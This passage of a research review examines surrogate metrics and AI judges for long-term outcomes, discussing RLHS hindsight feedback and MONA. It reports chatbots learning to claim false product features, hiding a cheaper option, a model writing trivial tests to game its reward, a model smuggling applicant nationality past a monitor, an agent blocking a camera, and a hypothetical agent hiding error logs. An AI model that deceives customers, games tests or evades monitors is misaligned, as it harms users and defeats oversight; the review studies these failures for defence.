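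David McKenzie, in the World Bank's *Using a Surrogate Index to estimate long-term treatment impacts*, describes a less obvious way for surrogacy to fail, in which an early measurement can predict late outcomes very well in past data but not for the people whom the treatment affects. His example is a wage subsidy for young women in Jordan. Suppose that of every 100 women, 40 always work, 30 work only while they receive the subsidy, and 30 never work. The subsidy raises the number employed at age 23 from 40 to 70. In older records, women who work at 23 nearly always work at 30 as well, so the index predicts about 30 extra women in work at age 30. But the women working at 23 in those records are the ones who always work. The 30 whom the subsidy brought into work stop when it ends, so the true long-term effect is zero.

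### How the index does against known results

Athey and colleagues tested the index on GAIN, a programme that helped welfare recipients in California find work in the 1980s. The Riverside experiment had 4,405 people in the programme and 1,040 in a control group. Over the next nine years, the programme raised average employment there by 6.4 percentage points. The researchers set these long-term results aside and tried to estimate them from early ones, using data on 13,725 people in three other places as the older records.

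| Early data used | Average effect so far (points) | Surrogate index (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 quarter | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 6 quarters | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 quarters | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 36 quarters (nine years) | 6.4 | 5.8 |

With six quarters of data, the index came within 0.3 points of the nine-year result, but one quarter of data was far too little. Assuming that the effect in those six quarters would last would have given an estimate nearly twice the nine-year result, because the programme's benefit was large at first and then faded.

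Athey and colleagues also report that the index cut the standard error by 35%. Their rounded standard errors, 0.6 points for the index and 1.0 or 1.2 for the nine-year estimate, suggest a slightly larger cut. Like a first-day forecast of a patch's costs, the index leaves out later events that the early data can't predict, such as job losses unrelated to the programme, and if surrogacy holds, everything it leaves out is noise.

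The test was fairly easy in one respect, because the outcome was average employment over all 36 quarters and the first six quarters made up a sixth of that average. An early measurement of a different kind, such as a judge's opinion of a patch, isn't part of the outcome it is meant to predict.

Athey and colleagues had the long-term data, so they could check the assumptions. With six quarters of early data, they found no sign that surrogacy failed, but comparability did fail. People in Riverside later worked about 1.1 percentage points less than people elsewhere with the same early record. A gap like this does not bias the estimated effect if it is the same for the treated and control groups, because it cancels when one average is subtracted from the other. But the estimate still depends heavily on both assumptions. Without surrogacy, the data are compatible with any effect from −18.6 to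 +12.4 points, and without comparability, with any effect from −7.6 to +19.4, so dropping either assumption leaves it unclear whether the programme helped.

Bernard and colleagues ran the same kind of test on nine randomised trials in development economics, lasting 5 to 20 years. The treatments included cash grants in Uganda, deworming in Kenya and psychotherapy in Pakistan. The index underestimated positive long-term effects by 0.05 standard deviations on average, and every prediction method they tried produced an underestimate. They suggest that the early surveys missed some of the ways the treatments worked and that the prediction formulas were biased. For the method they studied most closely, the bias was no smaller when the formula predicted outcomes more accurately in the older data.

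The index's standard errors were on average 52% as large as those from the real long-term outcomes, which can make up for the bias. If the real outcomes give a standard error of $\sigma$, the index has the smaller expected squared error when

$$0.05^2 + (0.52\,\sigma)^2 < \sigma^2$$

which means when $\sigma$ is above about 0.06 standard deviations. In a simple trial with two equal groups, that is fewer than about 580 people in each. This treats the average bias as if it applied to every trial, so it is only a rough guide.

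*Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints Based on Meta-Analysis with Surrogate Indices* (2025) also points out that a good result in one trial doesn't guarantee a good result in the next. Hung and Chen (2026) show that the standard index gives biased estimates for Job Corps, an American training programme, when unmeasured causes affect both the early and late results. Their alternative uses other variables as stand-ins for the unmeasured causes, and its estimates came close to the experimental results.

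### When the surrogate improves and patients die

Bernard and colleagues suggest treating the index as a reasonable lower bound on the true effect. This is sensible for programmes like the ones they studied, but dangerous for a treatment that could do harm the early measurements miss.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested such a treatment. Heart attack survivors who have frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly, so it was plausible that suppressing those beats with drugs would save lives. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), doctors had tried one or more of three drugs on 2,309 patients. A drug suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of them, and the trial randomly assigned these patients to an active drug or a placebo.

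Over an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, died, compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo, which made the death rate on the drugs 2.5 times as high. Arrhythmia deaths and non-fatal cardiac arrests together numbered 33 on the drugs and 9 on placebo. The researchers stopped this part of the trial.

All 730 patients had already responded to a drug as doctors wanted, so a doctor who judged the treatment by heartbeats alone would have counted every one as a success. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves a surrogate associated with better outcomes but makes the outcome itself worse.

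Such reversals seem to be uncommon in ordinary changes to online services. In *Evaluating for the Long Term*, Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) report on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities, most of whom weren't very worried about reversals. In 200 Netflix experiments, the decision at two weeks would have matched the decision at two months 95% of the time. But two months is not very long, and the experts said reversals are more likely with some kinds of change, including those to content quality and pricing. In one experiment, Facebook removed some quality checks, most importantly those against clickbait and pages full of adverts, from the ranking that a random group of users saw. After a month these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active.

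The same experts warn that a surrogate index can look more certain than it is. Its narrow error margins cover chance variation but not the possibility that an assumption is wrong. In a 21-month experiment at the music service Pandora, several methods that relied on ordinary user records gave biased estimates of the long-term effect of adverts, and some of those estimates were in the wrong direction.

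### What happens when a policy trains on the surrogate

We can treat a judge's score as a surrogate for how an action turns out months later. $W$ now denotes which policy took the action, the old one or one trained to raise the score. The Prentice criterion requires actions with the same score to turn out equally well, whichever policy took them.

Suppose the judge approves any action that looks sound. The developer has followed 100 of the old policy's actions for long enough to know how they turned out, and then trains a new policy on the judge's approval:

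| Actions out of 100 | Old policy | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 60 | 65 |
| Flawed, and looks flawed | 36 | 5 |
| Flawed, but looks sound | 4 | 30 |
| Approved by the judge | 64 | 95 |
| Sound, as predicted from approvals | 60 | 89 |

The judge approved 64 of the old policy's actions, and 60 of those (94%) were sound, so the developer has good reason to trust the judge. If 94% of the trained policy's 95 approved actions were also sound, there would be 89 sound actions, an improvement of 29, but the real improvement is 5. If the trained policy had instead produced 55 sound actions and 40 that only looked sound, the judge would still have approved 95, and the developer would have predicted the same improvement even though the results got worse.

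The surrogacy assumption fails here. An approved action has a 94% chance of being sound if it comes from the old policy and a 68% chance if it comes from the trained policy, so the chance of soundness depends very much on the policy even when the score is known. Comparability also fails, because the records come only from the old policy. Unconfoundedness still holds if the developer assigns tasks to the two policies at random, but that doesn't fix the other two failures. Collecting more of the old policy's results wouldn't fix them either, because it would only make the 94% estimate more precise.

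In this example, training changed how the policy gets approved, while the judge and the tasks stayed the same. Before training, an action usually looked sound because it was sound, but training also rewards flawed actions that look sound.

Sigerson and colleagues describe a similar failure on online platforms. A team finds that in past experiments, engagement after seven days predicted engagement after 60. It then sends users a notification every seven days. Seven-day engagement goes up, but for a reason absent from the past experiments, so the team can no longer infer much from it about engagement after 60 days.

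Using several early measurements makes it harder for a policy to raise them without improving the late outcome. In an example from Athey and colleagues, clicks on an advert predict purchases as long as the adverts are informative, but clickbait also gets clicks from people with no interest in the product. Adding the time people spend on the seller's website reduces the error, because people who came for the clickbait tend to leave. The added measurement helps less once training also rewards time on the website, because the policy can then learn to keep people there without selling them anything.

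Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, measured how well a judge's scores carry over from one version of a system to another. Five versions answered the same 4,961 prompts. A cheap judge scored the answers, and GPT-5 supplied ratings they treated as the truth. They learned to convert the judge's scores into GPT-5's ratings on one version, then applied the conversion to the others. It worked for a near-copy, a premium version and a version with a different prompt. For a version designed to be unhelpful, GPT-5's ratings averaged 0.31 lower than the conversion predicted.

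This is weaker evidence than a test against late outcomes, because GPT-5 rated the same answers the judge saw and nobody waited to see what the answers led to. None of the five versions had been trained to please the judge, but the conversion still failed for the version that behaved most differently.

### Predicting whether a change helps

Knowing whether a new version of an agent is better than the old one is often more useful to developers than knowing how any single action turned out. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, points out that this requires trial-level surrogacy, which means that across many past changes, the effect on the score predicts the effect on the outcome. Schultzberg proves that neither trial-level surrogacy nor the Prentice criterion implies the other.

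For example, suppose customers' satisfaction with a support agent depends only on reply length, but customers in some markets like long replies and customers in others dislike them. Each update goes to one market. The Prentice criterion holds within each update, because once you know a reply's length, knowing whether the agent was updated doesn't help you predict satisfaction. But you can't tell whether an update made customers happier just from knowing that it made replies longer. Conversely, every update could raise the score and the outcome by the same amount through unrelated mechanisms. The score would then perfectly predict which updates help, even though the Prentice criterion would fail in every one.

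Small differences in how a judge treats two versions can also reverse a result. In Schultzberg's example, the judge approves 90% of the old version's good outputs and wrongly approves 5% of its bad ones. The new version is better, with 65% good outputs instead of 63%, but the judge recognises only 87% of them:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{old: } & 0.90 \times 0.63 + 0.05 \times 0.37 = 0.5855 \\
\text{new: } & 0.87 \times 0.65 + 0.05 \times 0.35 = 0.5830
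\end{aligned}$$

A real gain of 2 points appears as a loss of 0.25 points, and testing on more tasks makes this estimate more precise without correcting it. Training on the score is more likely to cause the opposite error. If the new version were no better than the old one but the judge approved 10% of its bad outputs instead of 5%, the score would rise by 1.85 points.

Even a good surrogate may replace only some long experiments. In another of Schultzberg's examples, the effects measured with the score explain 60% of the variation in the real effects, and the company accepts a 10% risk of being wrong. It can release 14% of changes and reject 6% on the score alone, but must still test the other 80% on users. When Schultzberg tried the method on 183 real headline changes from the website Upworthy, the score explained about 2% of the variation in clicks, and every change needed a test. But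 the judge was rating how informative the headlines were, so a score designed to predict clicks might have done better.

A company that releases changes based on the score alone can also no longer tell whether the score still works, because it only measures outcomes for the changes it tests. Schultzberg proposes testing a random sample of high-scoring changes anyway. Landesberg and Narayan recommend that developers do a similar check for each new policy by collecting a small number of true outcomes and seeing whether the predictions are right on average.

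Both checks are harder to use during training if the true outcomes take six months to appear, because the policy will have changed by then. The developer can use the results to decide how far to trust the judge only if the current policy still earns approval in much the same way as the earlier one did.

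## Training on ratings given after a simulated outcome

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS* (Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation), tested hindsight feedback with simulated outcomes on chatbots that advise customers. They compared it with ratings that customers give as soon as the conversation ends. As far as they know, companies train current advice chatbots on these immediate ratings.

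### Foresight value and hindsight value

Suppose a customer wants a television with 8K resolution, but none on sale has it. An honest chatbot says so, and the customer leaves. A dishonest one says that a particular television has 8K, and the customer, now 95% sure that it does, buys it. A suitable purchase counts as 1, an unsuitable one as −1 and no purchase as 0. When the conversation ends, the deceived customer expects a value of 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.9, while the other expects 0. If customers' ratings follow these expectations, training on the ratings favours the lie. Once the television arrives, the deceived customer finds that it lacks 8K. The purchase then counts as −1, and a rating given at that point would favour honesty.

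Liang and colleagues call what the customer expects the foresight value. The hindsight value replaces the customer's beliefs with those of a world model, which is a model that predicts what will happen:

$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\big[EU(s,z)\big] \qquad\qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P^W}\big[EU(s,z)\big]$$

Here $z$ is the customer's state of mind after the conversation, and $s$ is the state of the world, such as which televisions have 8K. $EU(s,z)$ is how well things turn out on average for a customer with state of mind $z$ when the world is in state $s$. The foresight value takes $s$ from the customer's beliefs $b$, which depend on $z$, while the hindsight value takes it from the world model's distribution $P^W$.

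The conversation therefore affects the foresight value by changing both what the customer does and what the customer expects from it. A chatbot can raise the customer's hopes while making their decision worse. If the world model never reads the conversation, the chatbot can raise the hindsight value only by changing what the customer does.

Liang and colleagues also calculate how much a judge can miss by looking only $N$ steps ahead. If each step counts $\gamma$ times as much as the one before, everything after those $N$ steps can change the comparison between two policies by at most a fraction $\gamma^{N+1}$ of the largest possible difference. This fraction shrinks exponentially as $N$ grows, but slow effects can require a long simulation. With one step per day and $\gamma = 0.99$, the fraction is about 16% after six months and takes about 15 months to fall to 1%. The calculation assumes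 that the judge sees accurate outcomes, so errors in the simulation would add to this error.

### From advice to rating

Each training example is a comparison between two online stores, both with a chatbot:

1. A simulated customer with one firm requirement asks the chatbot about three products. The chatbot can see a table with each product's price and eight features, some of them marked as unspecified. The customer can't see the features and, in some versions, can't see the prices either.
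2. The customer reasons step by step, then buys one of the products or nothing.
3. The world model produces the outcome, for instance that the television does not have 8K.
4. The customer says which store gave the more satisfying service.

For immediate ratings, Liang and colleagues left out the third step. They collected 11,000 comparisons each for shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses, with 10,000 for training and 1,000 for validation. They tested the results on another 1,200 scenarios. In the main experiments, Llama-3.1-70B served as the customer, the judge and the world model. The work was published in conference proceedings in July 2026, but the chatbots were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, which came out in 2023 and 2024 and are far weaker than today's models.

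The chatbots were trained in two main ways. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) first fits a reward model to the comparisons, then trains the chatbot to score well on it. DPO (direct preference optimisation) skips the reward model and directly trains the chatbot to make the preferred conversations more likely.

The researchers measure success by the customer's utility, which they calculate from the product table regardless of what the customer thinks. Utility is 0 if the customer buys nothing, −1 if the product they buy fails the requirement, and otherwise the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid.

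In one test, a customer wanted the cheapest television with 8K. Options A and C both had 8K and cost $1,860 and $1,438, respectively. Option B cost $1,010, but its resolution wasn't specified. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings said that B had 8K, and the customer bought it. If B turns out not to have 8K, the utility is −1. The chatbot trained with hindsight recommended C, for a utility of 1,438/1,438 = 1. Buying A would have given 1,438/1,860 = 0.77.

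That second chatbot was trained with partial hindsight, where the judge sees only part of the outcome, such as whether the purchased product meets the requirement. With oracle hindsight, the judge sees everything, including what the other products offered. Partial hindsight is closer to real life, where people rarely find out much about the products they didn't buy, but it allows a different kind of deception. Another customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. A chatbot trained with partial hindsight said that only the $950 model qualified, and didn't mention a suitable one for $770. The customer bought the $950 model, for a utility of 0.81. A judge who sees only that the racks adjust has no reason to penalize the chatbot for the extra $180.

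### What the chatbots learned

The table gives the shopping results for Llama-2-7B, with ratings rescaled to run from −1 to 1:

| Training | Satisfaction rating | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, immediate ratings | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO, immediate ratings | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

Training on immediate ratings produced nearly perfect satisfaction but many unsuitable purchases. Only an unsuitable purchase gives a negative utility, so an average of −0.71 means that at least 71% of the simulated customers bought something that failed their requirement. PPO did significantly more damage than DPO, which fits the idea that harder training on a flawed rating makes the flaw matter more. Hindsight ratings removed most of the damage, but the resulting utility of 0.18 is still modest, since a chatbot that talked every customer out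 of buying anything would score 0. In some scenarios, however, nothing suitable is on sale, and 0 is the best possible score. The restaurant and course chatbots, built on Llama-3-8B, followed the same pattern. Immediate ratings raised satisfaction and lowered utility, while hindsight ratings improved utility substantially.

The same group then looked more closely at the false claims. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, gave Llama-3-8B 3,600 shopping scenarios before and after training on immediate ratings. In a third of them, the chatbot's product table showed that the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted. In another third it lacked the feature, and in the rest the table didn't specify. The researchers counted how often the chatbot told the customer that the product had it:

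| According to the product table | Claimed before training | Claimed after training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Unspecified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Before training, 73% of the chatbot's positive claims had support in the table. After training, 39% did, compared with the 33% expected from a chatbot that always said yes. The model's answers to multiple-choice questions suggested that it could still identify most of the facts but had become less likely to report them. Missing knowledge is therefore an unlikely explanation for the drop, and giving such a chatbot better product data wouldn't help much.

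Training on shopping alone also changed the models' scores on other tests. On HaluEval, which tests whether a model can detect made-up information in a text, guessing scores about 0.5. Llama-3-8B originally scored 0.57 for question answering, compared with 0.50 after training on immediate ratings and 0.58 after training with hindsight. The same three scores were 0.58, 0.51 and 0.60 for summaries, and 0.58, 0.57 and 0.62 for dialogue. For question answering and summaries, most of the gap between the two kinds of training arose because immediate ratings lowered the model's score, while hindsight raised it by only 0.01 or 0.02. Hindsight also beat immediate ratings on TruthfulQA, which asks questions that tempt models into false answers, and on parts of TrustLLM, which covers made-up facts, flattery and privacy. In one TrustLLM test, on whether particular uses of personal information are appropriate,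 the score (a correlation) was 0.615 for the original model, 0.603 after training on immediate ratings and 0.664 after training with hindsight.

### When people found out what they had bought

Liang and colleagues also ran the comparison with 200 people recruited online. Each person had a requirement to meet, asked a chatbot about the products, and then bought one or left. The chatbot was Llama-3-8B, trained with DPO on either immediate ratings or partial hindsight. Participants rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether their product met the requirement, rated the service again, and could keep the product or return it.

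| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People gave the two chatbots almost identical first ratings. Those talking to the dishonest chatbot had no idea that anything was wrong, so asking more people, or asking them to rate more carefully, would not have helped. The ratings differed only after people learned the outcome. The first rating was a fair guide to utility for the chatbot trained with hindsight, but it did not correlate significantly with utility for the other chatbot.

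The study had 200 participants but only ten scenarios, and the researchers generated the chatbots' replies in advance, so the evidence is limited to ten sets of replies from each chatbot. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings made false claims in eight of the ten scenarios, and the other chatbot made none. The p-value for the difference in utility, 4 × 10⁻⁸, was calculated by treating all 200 participants as independent, and it doesn't indicate how the chatbots would do on other products. Participants spent about five minutes on the task and had no money at stake. Those who left without buying learned nothing more, so anyone wrongly told that nothing was suitable would not have found out.

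A separate test checked whether Llama-3.1-70B was a fair substitute for human customers. In ten scenarios with 30 people each, the model preferred the same store as the majority every time, and its purchases matched people's 95% of the time. This supports using the model for this task, though matching the majority's preferred store in ten out of ten scenarios is compatible with a true agreement rate of around 75%.

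### If the simulation is wrong

Liang and colleagues argue that the world model can contain errors without bringing back the original problem, because the errors don't depend on what the chatbot tells the customer and so the chatbot has no incentive to distort them. This seems right about lying. If the world model wrongly simulates every $1,010 television as having 8K, a better sales pitch can't increase that error. But the chatbot does influence which television the customer buys, and it can get better ratings by steering customers towards televisions whose outcomes the world model simulates too favourably.

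There is a limit to how much this can cost. Suppose option $a$ is really worth $V(a)$ and the simulation is off by $e(a)$. Training favours the option with the highest $V(a) + e(a)$. If that is option $a$ when the best option is really $a^*$, then

$$V(a^*) - V(a) \le e(a) - e(a^*)$$

The loss can't be larger than the difference between the two errors, so an error that is the same for every option causes no loss.

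Of the two billing patches described earlier, A adds 6 hours to the team's work overall and B saves 1 hour. A simulation that understates A's maintenance by 5 hours scores A at −1 and B at 1, so training still favours B. A simulation in which the tax rules never change might miss all 10 hours of A's maintenance. A then scores 4, training favours it, and the company ends up 7 hours worse off per patch than with B. This can happen without the agent misleading anyone, as long as it tries both patches and receives their scores.

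Code also makes it harder to keep the simulation independent of the policy. In the shop example, the world model can look up a television's resolution without using the chatbot's text, but a simulation of a patch's effects over six months has to start from code the agent wrote. The developer can hide the agent's description and delete its comments, but training can still favour whatever style of code leads the simulation to predict few problems.

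Even in the shop example, the rating is not fully separated from what the chatbot said, because the judge reads the conversation as well as the outcome. A chatbot that vaguely warns that product details may vary might get a less harsh rating when the television disappoints. Basing approval on outcomes may also bring back multi-step reward hacking, which matters more for agents than for a chatbot that gives advice once.

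*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a world model as exploitable if one policy scores higher than another in the model but lower in the real environment. It proves that this is essentially unavoidable when the set of possible policies is large. For a relaxed definition, the paper derives a safe horizon, a length of time within which a developer can avoid exploitation. Effects that take months to appear are the most likely to fall outside it. The proof shows that misranked policies exist, but training might not find them, and the loss might be small if it did.

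Liang and colleagues tested a weaker world model by having Llama-2-7B simulate the outcomes for its own training. With PPO, utility was 0.12, compared with 0.18 for the much larger model and −0.71 for immediate ratings. The gap between 0.12 and 0.18 is small enough to be chance. In this test, then, a mediocre simulation was far better than none. But the world model only had to predict whether a product met a stated requirement, which is among the easiest outcomes to simulate. Predicting how a codebase will develop leaves much more room for errors that favour one option over another.

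*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) offers some evidence that policies don't always learn their simulator's weaknesses. The researchers took 441 pairs of plans that a model had written during training. Both plans in a pair answered the same prompt, but only one had scored points with the simulator. When shown both plans, the model couldn't reliably tell which one the simulator would prefer. The researchers take this as a sign that the model was not simply exploiting the simulator's preferences. However, the test would miss some exploitation, because training makes high-scoring plans more likely whether or not the model can explain their scores. The researchers also had people check 64 of the simulator's readings of plans. Where the simulator had recorded specific actions, people judged the reading reasonable in 86% of the checks.

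### Simulated people and longer stretches of time

RLHS simulates both a customer and an outcome, and several papers from 2026 suggest that the customer needs as much care as the outcome. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) compared assistants trained with simulated users against one trained on single replies in real conversations. The assistant trained without a simulator beat every assistant trained with a role-playing language model, and did about as well as one trained with a simulator that the researchers had fine-tuned. The customer in RLHS is also a role-playing model, although choosing between three products and leaving is much simpler than holding an open conversation.

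Real users can also react to a trained assistant in ways that the simulation left out. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026), training with imperfect simulated users taught an assistant useful strategies for asking questions, and these carried over to people. But people answered fewer questions from the trained assistant, which the simulation's simple model of impatience was not designed to capture. The researchers suspect that people stop once they feel they have said enough. Checking in advance that simulated users look realistic may not reveal such gaps. Raters for *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) judged 92.3% of its simulated examples usable or borderline, but they read fixed examples rather than using an assistant over time. The paper warns against treating simulation as a substitute for evaluation with real users.

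Improving simulated users doesn't by itself make the score reflect later outcomes. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (October 2026) trains an assistant to maximise its average rating across the turns of a conversation, so the score still leaves out anything that happens after the conversation ends. "Hindsight" has a different meaning in *HINT-SD* (2026), where a model reads an agent's failed attempt, finds the turn where it went wrong and writes feedback for that turn. This helps with credit assignment but adds no information about what happened after the attempt ended.

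RLHS itself simulates only a short period. One purchase leads to one result, so harms don't build up over months and nobody has to work out which of many actions caused them. *ReLiveGym* (2026) covers more time by running agents through weeks of replayed real events. After each simulated day, a record of the agent's past commitments, their outcomes, and statistics such as its number of false alarms is added to its context, so the agent can learn without any change to the underlying model. A second method starts three agents and accepts each day's commitments only from the one with the best results so far. To save money, the researchers drop weaker agents on days 2 and 7, so they may lose an agent whose decisions would have turned out well in the third week. Replayed events can show whether an alarm was false but, unlike a world model, they can't show what would have happened if somebody had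 acted on it.

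## Training on an overseer's forecast instead of the outcome

RLHS shows a judge the outcome before asking for a rating. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) instead recommends a method, developed at Google DeepMind, in which an overseer scores each action by forecasting how useful it will be, and nothing that happens afterwards can change the score. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Training is myopic, or short-sighted, because it counts only the reward for the current step, but the overseer considers later effects when giving approval.

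Training on an overseer's forecast is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking. A single-step reward hack is one undesired action that earns a high reward, such as telling a customer that a television has 8K when it doesn't. A multi-step hack needs at least two actions that work together, none of which would be enough alone. Suppose a coding agent first redirects the billing system's error messages to a file that nobody reads, then merges a series of careless patches. Redirecting the messages earns nothing by itself, and the patches would score badly if the team saw the errors, but together they give the agent an excellent record.

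To catch a multi-step hack, an overseer has to review a long sequence of actions, and the early ones may have spoiled the evidence about the later ones. Farquhar and colleagues think that single actions are easier to judge and that a hack confined to one action is usually less dangerous. MONA is therefore meant to remove the reward for multi-step hacks, even ones the overseer can't detect, and leaves single-step hacks to other methods.

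### Approval-directed agents

The idea goes back to Paul Christiano, who in 2014 described an agent called Arthur and a human overseer called Hugh. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action if Hugh considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Christiano calls this approval-directed behaviour. In chess, Arthur would make the moves Hugh would think are good, even when a goal-directed player would make better ones. Because an action has to look good to both Arthur and Hugh, the quality of Arthur's decisions is limited by whichever of them is less capable.

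Christiano accepted this limit because he expected mistakes to be milder than those of an agent with a slightly wrong goal, which has a reason to hide the error from its user. If Hugh is apathetic and rates actions superficially, Arthur works carelessly, and Hugh can notice and correct the problem.

The ratings have to reflect how bad a mistake would be. In Christiano's example, Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur drives. If Hugh would instead give −1,000 for driving onto a bridge that collapses, the expected rating is 0.99 − 10 = −9.01, and Arthur does not cross. An overseer who scores software patches needs the same kind of scale, because a patch might delete every customer record.

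### The two objectives

In ordinary reinforcement learning, training looks for the action that gives the best total of current and future rewards. MONA looks for the action with the best immediate reward plus approval:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{ordinary: } \pi(s_i) &= \operatorname{argmax}_{a}\Big( r(s_i,a) + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j,a_j)\Big]\Big) \\
\text{MONA: } \pi(s_i) &= \operatorname{argmax}_{a}\big( r^I(s_i,a) + r^A(s_i,a)\big)
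\end{aligned}$$

Here $s_i$ is the state of the world at step $i$, $a$ is an action, and $\pi$ is the policy. The episode ends at step $T$. Each reward $r$ counts $\gamma$ times as much as the one before it, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over possible outcomes. In the second line, $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the approval reward, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves later prospects.

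The judge who foresaw half of each billing patch's later cost gave an approval reward. That forecast was enough to rank patch B first, so training with MONA favours B without anyone checking the maintenance record. The incentivized episode is a single step, although the forecast covers six months.

The two objectives can disagree even when every score is the same. Suppose an agent writes tests and then writes code, which it scores with its own tests. A judge gives thorough tests 1.0 and easy ones 0.9. The agent's code then passes 70% of the thorough tests or all of the easy ones:

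| | Thorough tests | Easy tests |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for the tests | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Reward for the code | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| What ordinary training counts when choosing tests | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| What MONA counts when choosing tests | 1.0 | 0.9 |

Easy tests increase the reward for the next step, so ordinary training favours them. MONA favours thorough tests, but only because the judge slightly preferred them.

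Farquhar and colleagues also prove a theorem about agents' control incentives. An agent has a control incentive over something if it could score higher by setting that thing directly. When an ordinary agent chooses an action, it has a control incentive over every state and reward from then until the end of the episode. A MONA agent has one over the state its action immediately produces, the immediate reward and the approval, but not over any later state or reward.

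The proof uses a diagram in which arrows run from each variable to the variables it affects. An agent has a control incentive over a variable exactly when a path of arrows leads from its action, through that variable, to a reward that counts towards the action's score. Redirecting the error messages changes which errors the team sees next month, which changes next month's reward. That reward counts towards the action's score for the ordinary agent but not for the MONA agent, so only the ordinary agent has a complete path.

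A MONA agent still has an incentive to control the overseer's approval, so training can favour a patch description that makes the overseer too optimistic.

### Easy tests, biased loans and a blocked camera

The first experiment used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024, with 649 short programming problems for training and 500 for evaluation. For each problem, the model wrote ten tests and then wrote code to pass them. An unchanged copy of the model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The code's score was the fraction of the model's own tests that it passed, minus a penalty for length. Gemini already solved such problems well, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement through training.

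The researchers ran each method ten times. With ordinary training, the model scored higher on its own tests, but its code did worse on good tests that the researchers had held back. After about 500 steps of ordinary training, the model typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. When asked to sort a list of numbers, it tested only the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order. Its code returned the list unchanged, while the model trained with MONA sorted the list.

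Both methods used the same scores, and both models tried the hack during training. The difference was whether the reward for the code counted towards the tests. MONA removed the reward for writing easy tests, but it gave the model no positive reason to write thorough ones, since the judge ignored coverage. Any thoroughness probably came from the model's existing habits. If the model already wrote poor tests before training, the developer would need a better judge.

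The second experiment used made-up loan applications. The model first had to summarise an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. The model then accepted or rejected the applicant from the summary alone, earning 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one. The researchers built the data so that cash flow predicted the correct decision 70% of the time and nationality predicted it every time. The best average reward without using nationality was therefore 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

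In five runs of each method, MONA scored roughly 0.4 and ordinary training scored close to perfect. Neither model set off the monitor. When the researchers changed only the nationality in an application, the ordinarily trained model's score fell sharply, while the MONA model's barely moved. Ordinary training had taught the model to pass on nationality in the summary in a form that the monitor missed. The monitor's penalty doesn't seem to have caused this. The results were much the same in an experiment where the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, probably because the model already avoided mentioning it before training.

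The third experiment allowed longer sequences of actions, but in a toy world. A 4-by-4 grid contained two boxes and a hole, and an agent had 50 moves to push a box into the hole. It earned 1 point per box and lost 0.01 per move. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in, so the intended behaviour earned almost 1 point. An agent that first blocked the camera with a box could push both boxes into the hole and earn almost 2. For the approval reward, the researchers calculated how well a policy that behaved as intended would do from each position, then added random noise to imitate a poor forecaster.

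With accurate approval, an agent that looked one step ahead behaved as intended, while agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera. Noise in the approval made the one-step agent fail at the task more often. Counting a few more steps of real reward offset this, and even with heavy noise, the agent did well at some horizon without blocking the camera. A developer would have trouble finding that horizon in practice, because doing so requires a way to measure hacking that the agent hasn't already defeated.

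The agent blocked the camera more when approval had noise with a standard deviation of 0.9, almost the value of a box, than when it had no approval at all. But without approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all.

MONA can remove a hack as well as keep an agent from discovering it. Using MONA to retrain an agent that always blocked the camera took about as many steps as training a new agent.

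Farquhar and colleagues designed these tasks so that hacking would be rewarded and easy to see. They also tried a series of auctions, where they expected ordinary training to teach two bidders to take turns winning at very low prices. The bidders tried this but didn't settle on it, and ended up bidding as they did under MONA. When the paper came out, it was still unknown how much MONA would help or hurt performance on tasks not chosen for being hackable.

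### When approval came from playing the action forward

Forecasting is hard, so a developer might prefer to let an action play out and observe the result. The researchers tried this in the loan task. A frozen model, which training no longer changes, read the agent's summary and made the loan decision. That decision's score became the approval for the summary. Training still counted only one step, but multi-step reward hacking returned. The agent learned to write summaries that led the frozen model to use nationality in its decisions.

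Freezing the second model stops the agent from coordinating with its future self, but the agent can still learn how the frozen model reacts. The hack still takes two steps, even though only the agent is learning. The agent writes a summary that carries the information, and the frozen model uses that information to make a decision.

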